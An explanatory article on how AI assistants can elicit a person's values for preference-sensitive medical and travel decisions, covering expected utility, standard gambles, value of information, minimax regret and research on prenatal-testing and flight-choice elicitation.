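# How AI assistants learn what a person values in medical and travel decisions

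## Decisions that depend on what the person values

Preference elicitation is the task of finding out, by questions or from other evidence, how a person ranks and weighs the possible outcomes of a decision. An AI assistant depends on it when recommending a treatment or booking a trip. The assistant can learn from medical studies and flight records how likely each outcome is, but it has to find out separately how much a particular patient or traveller would mind that outcome, and people rarely state this in full.

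### Two patients and two travellers

The cases and numbers in this section are fictitious. A patient has had back pain for a year and can choose between surgery and physiotherapy. For anyone with this patient's scan and medical history, the chances are as follows.

| Result after a year | Surgery | Physiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting relief | 75% | 50% |
| Pain as it is now | 15% | 50% |
| A lasting complication, worse than the pain | 10% | 0% |

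Surgery offers a better chance of relief than physiotherapy, but it is also the only option that could leave the patient worse off. Suppose two patients, Ana and Ben, face these same odds. The pain has stopped Ana from doing most of what she enjoyed, and she would take a considerable risk to get rid of it. Ben finds it a nuisance. He has rearranged his week around it, and he dreads an operation that goes wrong. Both have read the table correctly, but Ana should have the surgery and Ben should have the physiotherapy.

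The right choice of flight can also depend on what the passenger values. Suppose two passengers have to change planes at a hub, and both face the same fares and delay statistics. With a 50-minute connection, they land at five in the afternoon, but 15% of the time they will miss the second flight and have to wait for the next morning's. With a connection of about four hours, they almost always land at eight in the evening. A holidaymaker with a free week ahead may well take the short connection, since the worst that can happen is a dull night in an airport hotel. A man who has to give a speech at his sister's wedding early the next morning should take the long one.

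### Utility and expected utility

Decision theory represents this difference with numbers. An outcome is one way things may turn out for the person, such as lasting relief or arrival the next morning. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is to one person, here from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Ana and Ben rank the three medical outcomes in the same order, so for both, relief has a utility of 1 and the complication a utility of 0. They differ over the middle outcome, the pain they have now, which in this example has a utility of 0.5 for Ana and 0.9 for Ben.

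The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For Ana, surgery comes to 0.75 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.825, and physiotherapy to 0.50 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.5 = 0.75. For Ben, the same calculation gives 0.885 for surgery and 0.95 for physiotherapy. The two options tie when the present pain has a utility of about 0.71. Surgery has the higher expected utility for people who rate the pain below that value, and physiotherapy for those who rate it above.

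The scale is specific to each person. Ben's 0.9 is the position of his pain between his own best and worst outcomes, so we can't tell whether he suffers more than Ana by comparing it with her 0.5.

A decision is preference-sensitive if the best option depends on what the person values. Many decisions don't meet this definition. If physiotherapy helped only one patient in twenty and surgery caused a complication in one case in a thousand, the two options would tie at a utility above 0.99 for living with the pain. Nearly everyone with troublesome pain would rate it lower than that and should have the operation. Whether a decision is preference-sensitive therefore depends on the utility at which the options tie and on how widely people's utilities spread around it.

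Real medical decisions can be much larger than this. *Utility Elicitation*, a set of university lecture slides by Boutilier, describes a model of prenatal testing that Chajewska and colleagues published in 1998. The model had 18 possible strategies (plans such as "do test A, and test B if A shows a problem") and 22 outcomes, and the researchers used 55 sets of utilities that clinical analysts had collected. Only four strategies were useful for the people in that database. The other 14 could be ruled out without asking a patient anything, but the choice among the remaining four still depended on the patient.

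### The standard gamble

The classical way to measure utilities like Ana's 0.5 and Ben's 0.9 is the standard gamble, in which a person states the highest risk of the worst outcome they would accept to escape a given state.

An interviewer offers Ben a hypothetical pill that will either end his pain for good or leave him with the complication. Ben would take it with a 99% chance of relief but refuse it at 70%. The interviewer moves the chance up and down between these two figures until, at 90%, Ben cannot choose between taking the pill and keeping his pain. The two are then worth the same to him. The pill's expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so living with the pain also has a utility of 0.9 for him. Ana would take the pill with a 50% chance of relief but no lower, so living with the pain has a utility of 0.5 for her.

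Few people can tell whether they become indifferent between a certain outcome and a gamble when the chance of winning is 85% or 90%, and their answers vary with how the question is asked. Boutilier also describes an easier version, the bound query, in which the interviewer fixes the probability and asks only whether the person prefers the certain outcome to the gamble. Each answer gives a lower or upper bound on the outcome's utility, but not its exact value.

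The choice of connection is already a question of this kind. The short connection gives an 85% chance of the best arrival and a 15% chance of the worst, while the long one guarantees the middle outcome, arriving at eight. If the wedding guest books the long connection because he prefers it, arriving at eight has a utility of at least 0.85 for him. For the holidaymaker who books the short one, that utility is at most 0.85. Neither has to state a number to make this booking.

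### Outcomes with many attributes

So far each outcome has had a single utility, but a trip or a treatment has many features that a person may care about, such as pain, price, arrival time, and weeks off work. These features are called attributes. Five attributes with four possible levels each make 1,024 different outcomes, which is too many to ask a person to consider a gamble for each one.

A common shortcut is to score the levels of each attribute separately from 0 to 1, multiply each score by the attribute's weight, and add the results. In Boutilier's example of choosing a car, colour has a weight of 0.2, the number of doors 0.3 and engine power 0.5. A red two-door car has the buyer's favourite colour and door count, which score 1 each, and its 280-horsepower engine scores 0.7. Its utility is 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. For the five attributes above, this method needs twenty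 scores and five weights instead of 1,024 utilities.

The saving depends on adding up separate scores, which is valid only if the person is indifferent between any two gambles that give the same odds on each attribute separately, however the attributes combine. People often are not indifferent in this way. Boutilier describes a second buyer who prefers red for a two-door car and blue for a four-door one, so no single score for red fits both cars. A traveller may not mind landing late, or landing on a night without buses, but mind very much if both happen on the same trip. An assistant that adds up separate scores will underrate how bad that combination is for her.

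### Uncertainty about the world and uncertainty about the person

An assistant advising Ben is uncertain both about the world (whether the operation would work) and about him (how bad he would find a complication and how well he lives with the pain). Likewise, an assistant advising the traveller does not know whether her first flight will be late or how much she would mind a night at the hub.

Better forecasts help an assistant predict outcomes, but not learn how much a person values them. Suppose that a new model, trained on thousands of operations, shows that surgery gives patients with this scan an 81% chance of relief and a 4% risk of a complication. The utility at which the two treatments are equally good then rises from 0.71 to about 0.89, so the right advice for everyone between those values changes from physiotherapy to surgery. Ben, at 0.9, is still slightly better off with physiotherapy.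 But the assistant cannot learn Ben's utility from the new model, and without it the assistant cannot tell whether the improved forecast should change its advice to him.

If the assistant could forecast each treatment's result with certainty, Ana and Ben would no longer disagree, since both rank relief above pain and pain above the complication. But this is true only because the example leaves out other effects, such as the weeks of recovery that follow even successful surgery. A patient who knew that surgery would cure her and that physiotherapy would halve her pain would still have to decide whether relieving the other half was worth an operation. Likewise, if a passenger were certain to make the short connection but it cost 80 euros more, no forecast could show whether arriving three hours earlier was worth 80 euros to them.

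An assistant can express uncertainty about a person's preferences as probabilities, just as it can with uncertainty about flights. The prior is what the assistant believes about those preferences before a piece of evidence, and the posterior is what it believes afterwards. Suppose half of all patients with this scan resemble Ana and half resemble Ben. The average utility of the present pain is then 0.7, and the treatments are almost equal, at 0.855 for surgery and 0.85 for physiotherapy. Then the patient mentions that she has given up her garden. If four in five patients like Ana would say this, but only one in five like Ben, the probability that she resembles Ana rises from 50% to 80%. The average utility of the present pain falls to 0.58, and surgery is now clearly better, at 0.84 against 0.79 for physiotherapy. Surgery would still be the wrong advice for one in five patients who make that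 remark, because they resemble Ben.

### How people use assistants for these decisions

Many people already take health questions to general-purpose chatbots. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 2,480 US adults in May 2026 and found that 29% use AI tools for health information and advice at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024. Much of this use involves little choosing between treatments. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), 25% of adults report having used a chatbot to find the cause of symptoms, 22% to get information about treatments and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. A January 2026 poll for Ohio State University's medical centre covered uses closer to preference-sensitive decisions. It found that 25% used AI to compare treatment options or to help make a treatment decision,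 according to HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026).

It is much less clear how many people act on the advice without first seeing a doctor. The Western Journal's *Nearly One-in-Six Americans Have Acted on AI Medical Advice* reports on a survey released in August 2026 by the insurance-comparison site Insuranceopedia, in which 15.2% of 1,250 insured adults had skipped, delayed or sought treatment based on AI advice. The Ohio State poll put the share at 51%. In eHealth's *Half of Americans Say They Turn to AI for Medical Advice* (2026), 49% of insured adults had asked AI for medical advice and 63% of those had acted on it without a doctor, or about 31% of the whole group.

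None of the three numbers deserves much weight on its own. Differences in wording probably explain much of the spread between them. Ohio State asked about "an important decision" on health care, which can cover far more than skipping, delaying or seeking treatment. All three surveys could also count decisions that are not reckless, such as booking an appointment on a chatbot's advice. Insuranceopedia and eHealth have a business interest in health insurance, and both left out the uninsured.

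Patients' attitudes partly limit what a medical assistant can do. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports that in a West Health–Gallup survey of 5,330 adults, 56% would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could override them, but only 9% would be if no doctor reviewed them. An assistant also learns only as much about patients' values as they are willing to share. Pew Research Center found that among people who use chatbots for health, 29% were extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with one, 42% were somewhat comfortable, and 26% were not too or not at all comfortable.

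In travel, developers have moved from giving advice towards making the purchase. The product manager Byers (2026) writes in *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search* that Google's AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, can compare flights and hotels using live data, draw up an itinerary, track fares and book a hotel. Sood (2026) reports in *Google is turning AI Mode into an all-in-one travel agent* that hotel booking is available in the United States, where the user picks the room and pays through Google Pay. AI Mode did not book flights at that point, and Byers told PhocusWire that Google was still considering it.

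Other companies describe assistants that keep track of what the traveller wants. The booking platform Agoda extended its assistant to 21 markets in November (Agoda, 2026). Agoda says the assistant plans trips, compares options, checks prices and availability, and takes users through to booking, while retaining their preferences as the plan develops. It does not explain how the assistant weighs those preferences against each other. Lola, an assistant backed by Booking.com, asks follow-up questions, learns about its users and makes reservations within the same conversation, according to Engadget's *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (2026).

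Travellers have been slower to let AI agents book for them. PYMNTS's *Expedia Says Travelers Plan With AI Agents but Book Direct* reports that Expedia's chief executive, Ariane Gorin, finds the agents strongest at helping people discover trips, while travellers still prefer to book with brands they trust. They have some reason for caution. Engadget mentions a traveller bound for Naples, Italy, whose AI concierge booked a non-refundable hotel in Naples, Florida. A request for confirmation before booking might have caught the mistake.

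That error concerned a fact, which the traveller could easily have corrected. An assistant's estimate of how much he would mind a missed connection is harder to check, and there are three views on how the assistant should make it. The first is that it should ask the person a few well-chosen questions and base its recommendation on the answers. The second is that it should predict the answers from other evidence, such as past choices, records, conversation and the preferences of similar people. The third is that people often have no settled preference about outcomes they have never experienced, so the assistant should help them work out what they want before they choose.

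## The case for asking: questions chosen by their effect on the decision

A good decision rarely requires knowing a person's whole utility function. The choice between surgery and physiotherapy for Ana's back depended on whether she rated her present pain above or below about 0.71, so a rating of 0.5 would have led to the same choice as 0.6. An assistant should therefore work out which facts about the person could change its recommendation and ask only about those.

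Asking a person about every possible outcome would take too long. *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller, 2013; first appeared in 2000) describes interviews in which pregnant women rated about ten possible outcomes of prenatal testing per hour. A full model of that decision has 108 outcomes, so rating them all would take almost eleven hours. Practitioners also told Chajewska and Koller that people become much more likely to give inconsistent answers after the first few questions, as they tire.

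Doctors have sometimes avoided the interview by using one set of utilities for everyone. According to *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000), this practice led to the recommendation that all women above 35 have prenatal testing. But women differ widely in how much they would mind the possible outcomes. In a survey of 186 pregnant women (*Preference assessment of prenatal diagnosis for Down syndrome*), the mean utility of a miscarriage was 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.31. With that much variation, advice that suits the average woman can be badly wrong for many others.

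### What a question is worth

Suppose a patient, Clara, has a damaged knee (the numbers are again fictitious). Surgery has a 90% chance of restoring full function, with a utility of 1, and a 10% chance of causing a bad complication, with a utility of 0. Without surgery, she is certain to go on having moderate pain. The assistant's prior treats all values between 0.6 and 1 as equally likely for u, the utility she gives to living with that pain.

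Surgery has an expected utility of 0.9, and living with the pain has an average utility of 0.8. If the assistant has to advise Clara without asking her anything, it should recommend surgery.

Now suppose the assistant can ask one yes-or-no question. Asking whether u is above 0.8 would cut the range in half, but the question has no value because neither answer lets the assistant do better than recommending surgery. To ask it, the assistant would say, "Would you rather keep the pain than take a pill that has an 80% chance of curing it and a 20% chance of causing the complication?" If she says no, u lies between 0.6 and 0.8, with an average of 0.7, and surgery is still better. If she says yes, u lies between 0.8 and 1, with an average of 0.9, which only ties with surgery.

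Asking whether u is above 0.9 divides the range less evenly but is more useful. Clara has a one-in-four chance of saying yes. If she does, the average of u is 0.95, so she should live with the pain, and she gains 0.05 over surgery. If she says no, the advice stays the same. The question is therefore worth 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125.

This number is the question's value of information, meaning how much the answer is expected to improve the decision. For a yes-or-no question, the calculation is:

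value = P(yes) × (best expected utility after a yes) + P(no) × (best expected utility after a no) − (best expected utility now)

The value depends on where the assistant sets the dividing line.

| Is u above... | Chance of yes | Best option after yes | Best option after no | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 75% | Surgery, 0.90 | Surgery, 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 50% | Tie at 0.90 | Surgery, 0.90 | 0 |
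| 0.85 | 37.5% | No surgery, 0.925 | Surgery, 0.90 | 0.0094 |
| 0.90 | 25% | No surgery, 0.95 | Surgery, 0.90 | 0.0125 |
| 0.95 | 12.5% | No surgery, 0.975 | Surgery, 0.90 | 0.0094 |

Learning u exactly would also be worth 0.0125. The assistant would change its advice only if u were above 0.9, which has a probability of one in four, and the average gain in that case would again be 0.05. The question at 0.9 already separates the patients who should have surgery from those who should not, so a more precise answer cannot improve the choice.

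On this scale, 0.0125 is worth as much to Clara as lowering the risk of the complication from 10% to 8.75%. That is an average across patients. Three in four get the same advice as before, and the fourth avoids an operation she would have been better off without, which can be worth as much as 0.1 to her. This average gain easily justifies a minute of conversation when the worst outcome is a lasting injury, but it might not when the worst outcome is a poor seat on a short flight.

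The same calculation shows when to stop asking. The expected loss of stopping is how much worse the recommended option is than the person's best option, averaged over all the utilities the person might have. For Clara, it is 0.0125 before any question and zero after the question at 0.9, whichever answer she gives. An assistant that accepts an expected loss of up to 0.02 would therefore recommend surgery straight away, while one that accepts at most 0.01 would ask her that question first.

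### Choosing without a prior

If the assistant knows that u lies between 0.6 and 1 but not which values are more common, it cannot calculate an average. It can still calculate regret, the utility lost by taking the recommended option instead of the one best for that person.

The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The regret from surgery is largest if Clara hardly minds the pain. At u = 1, her utility would be 1 without surgery and her expected utility is 0.9 with it, so the regret is 0.1. The regret from forgoing surgery is largest at u = 0.6, where it is 0.3. The rule therefore favours surgery, and the assistant can guarantee that Clara loses no more than 0.1 in expected utility by following its advice.

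The question at 0.9 reduces the largest regret to zero whichever way she answers. A no to the question at 0.8 would prove that surgery is right for her. But after a yes, u could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1, so either option could still leave her with a regret of 0.1.

Expected utility and minimax regret both favour surgery for Clara, but they can disagree. Suppose nine in ten patients with her knee rate the pain at 0.95, and the tenth rates it at 0.6. The average is 0.915, so an assistant that maximises expected utility with this prior would advise against surgery. Minimax regret still favours surgery, because it doesn't account for how rare a rating of 0.6 is. That wastes useful information if the figures are sound, but the cautious rule is easier to justify if they come from a few dozen patients at one hospital.

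### The prenatal-testing studies

Chajewska, Koller and Parr applied value of information to a real medical decision. A pregnant woman can be tested for Down's syndrome by chorionic villus sampling or amniocentesis, or have neither test, and then has to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. Both tests increase the risk of miscarriage. Chorionic villus sampling increases it more, but it is more accurate than amniocentesis and doctors can do it earlier. A strategy is a plan for which test to have, if any, and what to do after each result.

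The outcomes combine five attributes: the test (three possibilities), whether the fetus has Down's syndrome (two), whether the pregnancy continues, miscarries or is terminated (three), whether the woman has accurate, inaccurate or no knowledge of the fetus's condition (three), and whether she later has a successful pregnancy (two). This gives 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 outcomes.

The program starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the woman's utilities that the researchers estimate from the utilities of other women. The prior serves the same purpose as the range from 0.6 to 1 in Clara's case, except that every outcome now has a range.

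The program then finds the best strategy for a woman whose utilities equal the averages in that distribution. Using the averages gives each strategy the same expected utility as averaging over the whole distribution would, because a strategy's expected utility is a sum of utilities multiplied by fixed probabilities.

The program then picks the question with the highest value of information. Each possible question is a bound query, the yes-or-no form of the standard gamble, for one outcome and one probability p of winning. Since p can be any number between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many questions, but Chajewska and colleagues prove that the best p for any outcome is always a point at which two strategies tie, which is 0.9 in Clara's case. They also show that the number of strategies worth considering for each outcome grows only in proportion to the size of the decision tree, which keeps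 the search manageable.

The program does not need the exact utility of any outcome, so it usually moves on to another one after each answer, unlike an interviewer running a full standard gamble.

After each answer, the program removes the utilities that the answer rules out and estimates the expected loss from stopping. To estimate this loss, it draws many possible sets of utilities from the remaining distribution, finds the best strategy for each, and averages how much worse the current recommendation would do. If the average is below a preset threshold, the program stops and recommends a strategy. Otherwise it asks another question.

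The researchers tested the program on the utility functions of 51 women from an earlier interview study. For fivefold cross-validation, they divided the women into five groups, estimated the prior from four and tested the program on the fifth, then repeated this until they had tested it on every group. The program got the answers to its questions from the women's stored utilities, not from the women themselves. The researchers ran the test separately for each maternal age, assuming that a woman's utilities do not change with age, and tried two thresholds for the expected loss.

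| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions, depending on age | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Largest number of questions | 16 | 16 |
| Average utility loss, depending on age | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Worst utility loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

These are few questions for a model with 108 outcomes. The questions were also fairly easy. People find a gamble hardest to judge when p is close to their indifference point. On average, the program's first question was 0.41 away from that point, the second 0.21 and the third 0.13. The program's estimate of the expected loss was usually too high, so it was more likely to ask an unnecessary question than to stop too soon.

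The worst losses are less reassuring, since a loss of 0.28 is as bad as a 28-percentage-point increase in the chance of getting the worst outcome instead of the best. This can happen even when the program works as intended, because the stopping rule limits the average loss over the women who might have given the same answers, and one of them can still lose far more. The stricter threshold cut the worst loss by more than two-thirds and added between three and five questions on average, which seems worthwhile for a decision this serious.

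The data are also incomplete. Chajewska and Koller, who used the same interviews, explain that each woman rated only 22 outcomes and that they treated the rest as missing. In a model of 108 outcomes, much of each woman's "true" utility function was therefore probably a statistical estimate, which may have made the women look more predictable than they were.

Two years before this study, Chajewska had worked with other colleagues to sort women into groups in *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues, 2013), the 1998 paper behind the prenatal model in Boutilier's slides. They measured the distance between two women by how much each would lose, on average, by following the strategy that was best for the other, and then repeatedly merged the closest groups.

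For every age considered, this produced four groups, one for each useful strategy, and all the members of a group could follow its strategy without any loss. Women in the same group sometimes had very different utilities. This is good evidence that making a decision seldom requires knowing the whole utility function, because two women can disagree about many outcomes and still be best served by the same plan.

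The 1998 method places a new woman in a group using a fixed tree of yes-or-no questions. In some she compares two outcomes, and in others an outcome and a gamble. The tree for teenagers needed at most six questions and the one for 45-year-olds at most five. For teenagers, the most important question was how they would feel about having no test and then a child with Down's syndrome. The condition is so rare at that age that only an extreme answer would justify a test. For 45-year-olds, the result depended more on their attitudes to miscarriage and abortion, since they have the highest risk of an affected pregnancy and the tests can cause a miscarriage.

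The 1998 researchers chose each question in the tree to separate the groups as cleanly as possible. Confusing two strategies that are almost equally good for a woman therefore counted as much as confusing two that differ greatly, a weakness the later method avoids. The tree also gives no estimate of how much she might lose by following the final recommendation.

Chajewska, Koller and Parr report that their program asked far fewer questions than the 1998 method in the same domain, and that its average loss was similar at the looser threshold and much smaller at the stricter one. The reduction in questions is clearest at the looser threshold. At the stricter one, the program averaged 5.9 to 9.0 questions, while the two trees shown in 1998 needed at most six, though they covered a smaller model.

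### Planning several questions ahead

The 2000 program evaluates each question as though it were the last, which can make a useful question look worthless. Asking Clara whether u is above 0.8 has no value by itself, but if she says yes, the assistant can then ask whether it is above 0.9, and the two questions together are worth 0.0125. Ignoring this does no harm in her case, because the question about 0.9 is worth just as much alone. In some other decisions, no single question can change the recommendation.

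*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example with six outcomes arranged in a circle. The user likes two neighbouring outcomes, but the assistant does not know which two. Liked outcomes have an average utility of 0.95 and the others 0.05. Each of six risky options leads to one of two neighbouring outcomes, with a 50% chance of either. A seventh, safe option has an average utility of 0.75.

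Before any question, each risky option has an expected utility of 0.35, far below the safe option's 0.75. Suppose the assistant asks about one outcome and the user likes it. The other liked outcome could be on either side, so the best risky option then has an expected utility of 0.725, still below the safe option. If the user says no, the safe option is even further ahead. An assistant that looks only one question ahead would conclude that asking is pointless and recommend the safe option.

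But two or three well-chosen questions are enough to identify the pair, and the matching risky option has an expected utility of 0.95. In Boutilier's example, each question lowers utility by 0.02, so asking them lowers it by at most 0.06, while choosing the matching option raises it by 0.20 if the answers are correct.

Boutilier treats the whole conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for choosing a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the person's utility function, which stays the same throughout. At each step, the assistant can either recommend an option, which ends the conversation, or ask a question. Each question carries a penalty, and the answer changes the probabilities the assistant assigns to the possible utility functions.

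The value of recommending an option is its expected utility. The value of asking a question is the average value of the situations its possible answers lead to, minus a penalty for asking. Those situations may call for more questions, so the calculation covers whole sequences of questions. The assistant chooses the action with the highest value. It stops asking when no further sequence of questions would add enough value to outweigh the penalty, so it needs no separate threshold for stopping.

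The cost can stand for the person's time, or for how hard or unpleasant a question is. It has to be on the same scale as the utilities, but Boutilier does not say how a designer should measure it. Asking a pregnant woman to compare a miscarriage with a gamble on her own death clearly has a higher cost than asking a traveller about legroom, but it is hard to say whether that cost is 0.001 or 0.02. The difference matters because one question in Clara's case is worth only 0.0125, which lies between the two.

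Planning ahead also takes a lot of computing. For a problem with only four outcomes and six options, the program spent an average of about 3.3 hours preparing on a computer of the time. It could then choose each action in a few hundredths of a second. Boutilier calls the results preliminary. He reports that the program generally asked few questions but often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical ones because its estimates of their value were too rough. The example shows that looking one question ahead can fail badly, but it is less clear how often this happens in real medical or travel decisions. The prenatal program did well without planning further ahead.

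### Asking questions under minimax regret

An assistant can also choose questions without using a prior to judge its advice. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, start with upper and lower limits on the utility of each outcome. Each answer to a question about a gamble raises a lower limit or reduces an upper one. After every answer, the program recalculates which option has the smallest maximum regret, and stops asking once that regret is low enough.

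Choosing the next question is harder than it was for Clara. One cautious approach is to pick the question that would reduce the maximum regret most if the person gave the less helpful answer. This worked very badly in simulations. Often every available question had one answer that brought no improvement, so the program stopped asking. This happened after five questions at most, when the average loss was still 0.3.

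Weighting each of the two answers by its probability solved this problem. Wang and Boutilier tested the approach on simulated bidders in an auction with three goods, 27 possible decisions and eight outcomes. The average loss was below 0.1 after five questions and close to zero within 20. The guaranteed limit on the loss fell more slowly, taking up to 20 questions to drop below 0.1. Many of the later questions therefore mainly proved that the recommendation was good. That proof may be worth having before an operation, but few travellers would answer 15 more questions to get it.

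To judge how likely each answer is, the program must make some assumption about people's utilities. It uses this assumption only to choose questions, so if the assumption is wrong, the person may have to answer more of them, but the guarantee still holds.

Wang and Boutilier also tested the method on flights from Toronto to San Francisco. The program chose from 20 flights, taking into account delays, missed connections, the journey to the hotel and the risk of losing the room. In one version, the simulated travellers had similar utilities and the program started with a rough estimate of them. The loss then fell to zero within four questions in all 40 runs. As in the prenatal study, a good prior greatly reduced the number of questions needed. But the simulated travellers always answered correctly, so the result is evidence about the method of choosing questions and only weak evidence about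 real passengers.

People struggle to compare trips or treatments that differ in more than five or six attributes at once. Scoring each attribute separately makes the questions easier, but it misses combinations, such as landing late on a night without buses. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, avoid both problems by grouping attributes that affect each other. An attribute can belong to more than one group.

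Most of the questions then concern a single group. An assistant could ask a traveller to compare arriving at eight with buses running and arriving at midnight without them, with the price and hotel unchanged. Her answer shows how she ranks combinations within the group, but not how much the group matters compared with the others. To learn that, the assistant has to ask about complete outcomes, but only two for each group, one with the group at its best and one with it at its worst, while all other attributes stay at a standard level. Braziunas and Boutilier also replace requests for exact numbers with simple comparisons and yes-or-no questions about gambles, which are easier to answer.

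### Small samples, wrong answers and missing attributes

A prior based on few people can mislead the assistant about how much it still needs to know. The prenatal study used data from 51 women at a single centre in San Francisco, out of 70 interviewed, because only those 51 had completed the whole interview. With so small a sample, the researchers used a bell curve for each outcome and assumed that the outcomes were unrelated. But Chajewska and Koller found that a model with three distinct groups fitted the same women better than a model with one, though they warn that the sample is too small to establish the true pattern.

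The assistant uses the same prior to decide when to stop asking questions, which is risky. Suppose it had learned about knee pain from patients who all rated it between 0.6 and 0.85. It would calculate an expected loss of zero and recommend surgery without asking Clara anything. If her figure were 0.97, she would lose 0.07, and the calculation would not show it.

A wider prior reduces this risk but requires more questions. Using the prior only to select questions, as Wang and Boutilier do, preserves the guarantee as long as the original limits are wide enough to include the person. Chajewska and Koller suggest asking extra questions when someone's answers are unusual for the population. This is sensible, but it can only help people who have already been asked something. A medical assistant should therefore probably ask at least one question near the point where the options tie, even if its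 prior implies that none is needed.

The 2000 prenatal program and Wang and Boutilier's method also treat every answer as correct. If Clara misunderstands the gamble and says u is above 0.9 when it is really 0.7, the assistant will permanently rule out her true utility. It will advise against surgery with complete confidence, and she will lose 0.2.

Boutilier's POMDP allows for this by giving each type of question a probability of a wrong answer. The assistant then treats values that conflict with the answer as less likely, but does not rule them out. In several of his experiments the error rate was 3%. If Clara's answers had that error rate, the question at 0.9 would be worth 0.00875 instead of 0.0125. At 10% it would be worth nothing, because a yes would leave only a 75% chance that u was above 0.9. The average of u would then be exactly 0.9, and the two options would tie.

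That calculation probably overstates the harm, because it gives an error the same probability whatever Clara's utility is. People are most likely to answer wrongly when they are close to indifferent, and those errors would do Clara little harm. If u is 0.89 and she says it is above 0.9, she loses 0.01 by avoiding surgery. The harmful mistakes come from people who misread the question or do not understand probabilities. Repeating the question may not help, since they are likely to misunderstand it the same way again. An assistant would do better to describe the choice differently and see whether the answer changes.

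Finally, all these methods can ask only about outcomes included in the model. Suppose Clara looks after her father, who cannot get out of bed without help, and surgery would leave her on crutches for six weeks. Questions about pain or complications won't reveal this problem, and the estimated loss will fall to zero even though the recommendation may be wrong. Before making a recommendation, the assistant should ask whether anything else about the options matters to her. If she mentions her father, it can add the recovery period to the model and compare the options again.

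## What to ask a traveller when delays are uncertain

An assistant usually needs to ask fewer questions to plan a trip around possible delays than to help someone choose a prenatal test. It can estimate the delays from records of past journeys, so it often needs only one number from the traveller. This is how much worse it is for them to be late than early or, if a delay could make them miss a flight, how bad missing it would be. If the options also differ in price, the assistant needs to know how much money an hour is worth to them.

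### How much spare time to allow

Suppose Dina (fictitious, like the other travellers in these examples) is driving to a job interview. The drive takes 40 minutes on a clear road, plus a traffic delay she can't predict. Her buffer is the time she allows beyond the 40 minutes. If the delay is shorter than the buffer, she arrives early and has to wait. If it is longer, she arrives late. Let e be how much she dislikes each minute of waiting, and l how much she dislikes each minute of lateness.

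To find the best buffer, consider what happens if she leaves one minute earlier. Let p be her current chance of being late. With probability 1 − p she would have been on time anyway, so the extra minute only adds to her wait and costs her e. With probability p she would have been late, so the extra minute saves her l. It is worth leaving earlier until the two sides balance:

p × l = (1 − p) × e, which gives p = e / (e + l)

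If a late minute is nine times as bad for Dina as an early one, she should accept a 1 in 10 chance of being late. If it is 49 times as bad, she should accept only 1 in 50.

The assistant then uses the forecast to convert this chance into minutes. Suppose delays average 20 minutes and follow an exponential distribution, in which longer delays are steadily rarer. The chance of a delay longer than b minutes is then exp(−b/20). This equals 1 in 10 at b = 20 × ln 10, or about 46 minutes, and 1 in 50 at b = 20 × ln 50, or about 78 minutes. Dina should leave 86 minutes before the interview in the first case and 118 minutes in the second.

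The assistant can't calculate the buffer from the average delay alone. If delays followed a bell curve with the same average and the same spread, the 1 in 10 buffer would still be 46 minutes, but the 1 in 50 buffer would be 61 minutes instead of 78. The more a traveller minds being late, the more their plan depends on how well the assistant forecasts rare, long delays.

The estimate of Dina's own ratio can be much rougher. If her true ratio is 9 and the assistant assumes 12, the buffer is five minutes too long, and she loses the equivalent of less than one minute of waiting. Large errors matter more, especially when the guess is too low. If her ratio is 49 and the assistant assumes 9, she loses the equivalent of 48 minutes of waiting on an average trip, compared with 16 for the opposite mistake, so an assistant that has to guess should guess high.

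The assistant could also ask, "Would you rather arrive 40 minutes early or two minutes late?" If Dina prefers to be early, a late minute is more than 20 times as bad for her as an early one, which is enough to tell a ratio of 9 from a ratio of 49. If half of all travellers have each ratio, the best buffer without asking is 68 minutes, and knowing the answer is worth about six minutes of waiting on average. If delays averaged only five minutes, the answer would be worth a minute and a half, and the question would hardly be worth the time it takes.

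### What unpredictable delays cost

Fosgerau and Karlström (2010), in *The value of reliability*, reach the same rule for the chance of being late and also work out how much uncertainty costs a traveller who follows it. If a minute of travel costs t, the total cost of a trip with the best buffer is:

cost = t × (average travel time) + (e + l) × H × (standard deviation of travel time)

The standard deviation measures how widely travel times spread around their average. H depends on the chance of being late that suits the traveller best and on the shape of the distribution, but not on its width. So for a given traveller and shape, the loss from uncertainty is proportional to the standard deviation.

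To see why, suppose every trip's difference from the average travel time doubles. If Dina also doubles the gap between the average and the time she allows, she will be late on the same days as before, but she will be twice as late or twice as early each time. Her chance of being late is still e / (e + l), so this is again her best plan, and her cost from being early or late doubles.

With a ratio of 9 and a 46-minute buffer, Dina on average waits 28 minutes and is two minutes late, counting the days when she is on time as zero. Two minutes of lateness are as bad for her as 18 minutes of waiting, so the waiting and lateness together are as bad as 46 minutes of waiting. If the average and standard deviation of the delay both rise from 20 to 40 minutes, her best buffer rises to 92 minutes, and the waiting and lateness together become as bad as 92 minutes of waiting.

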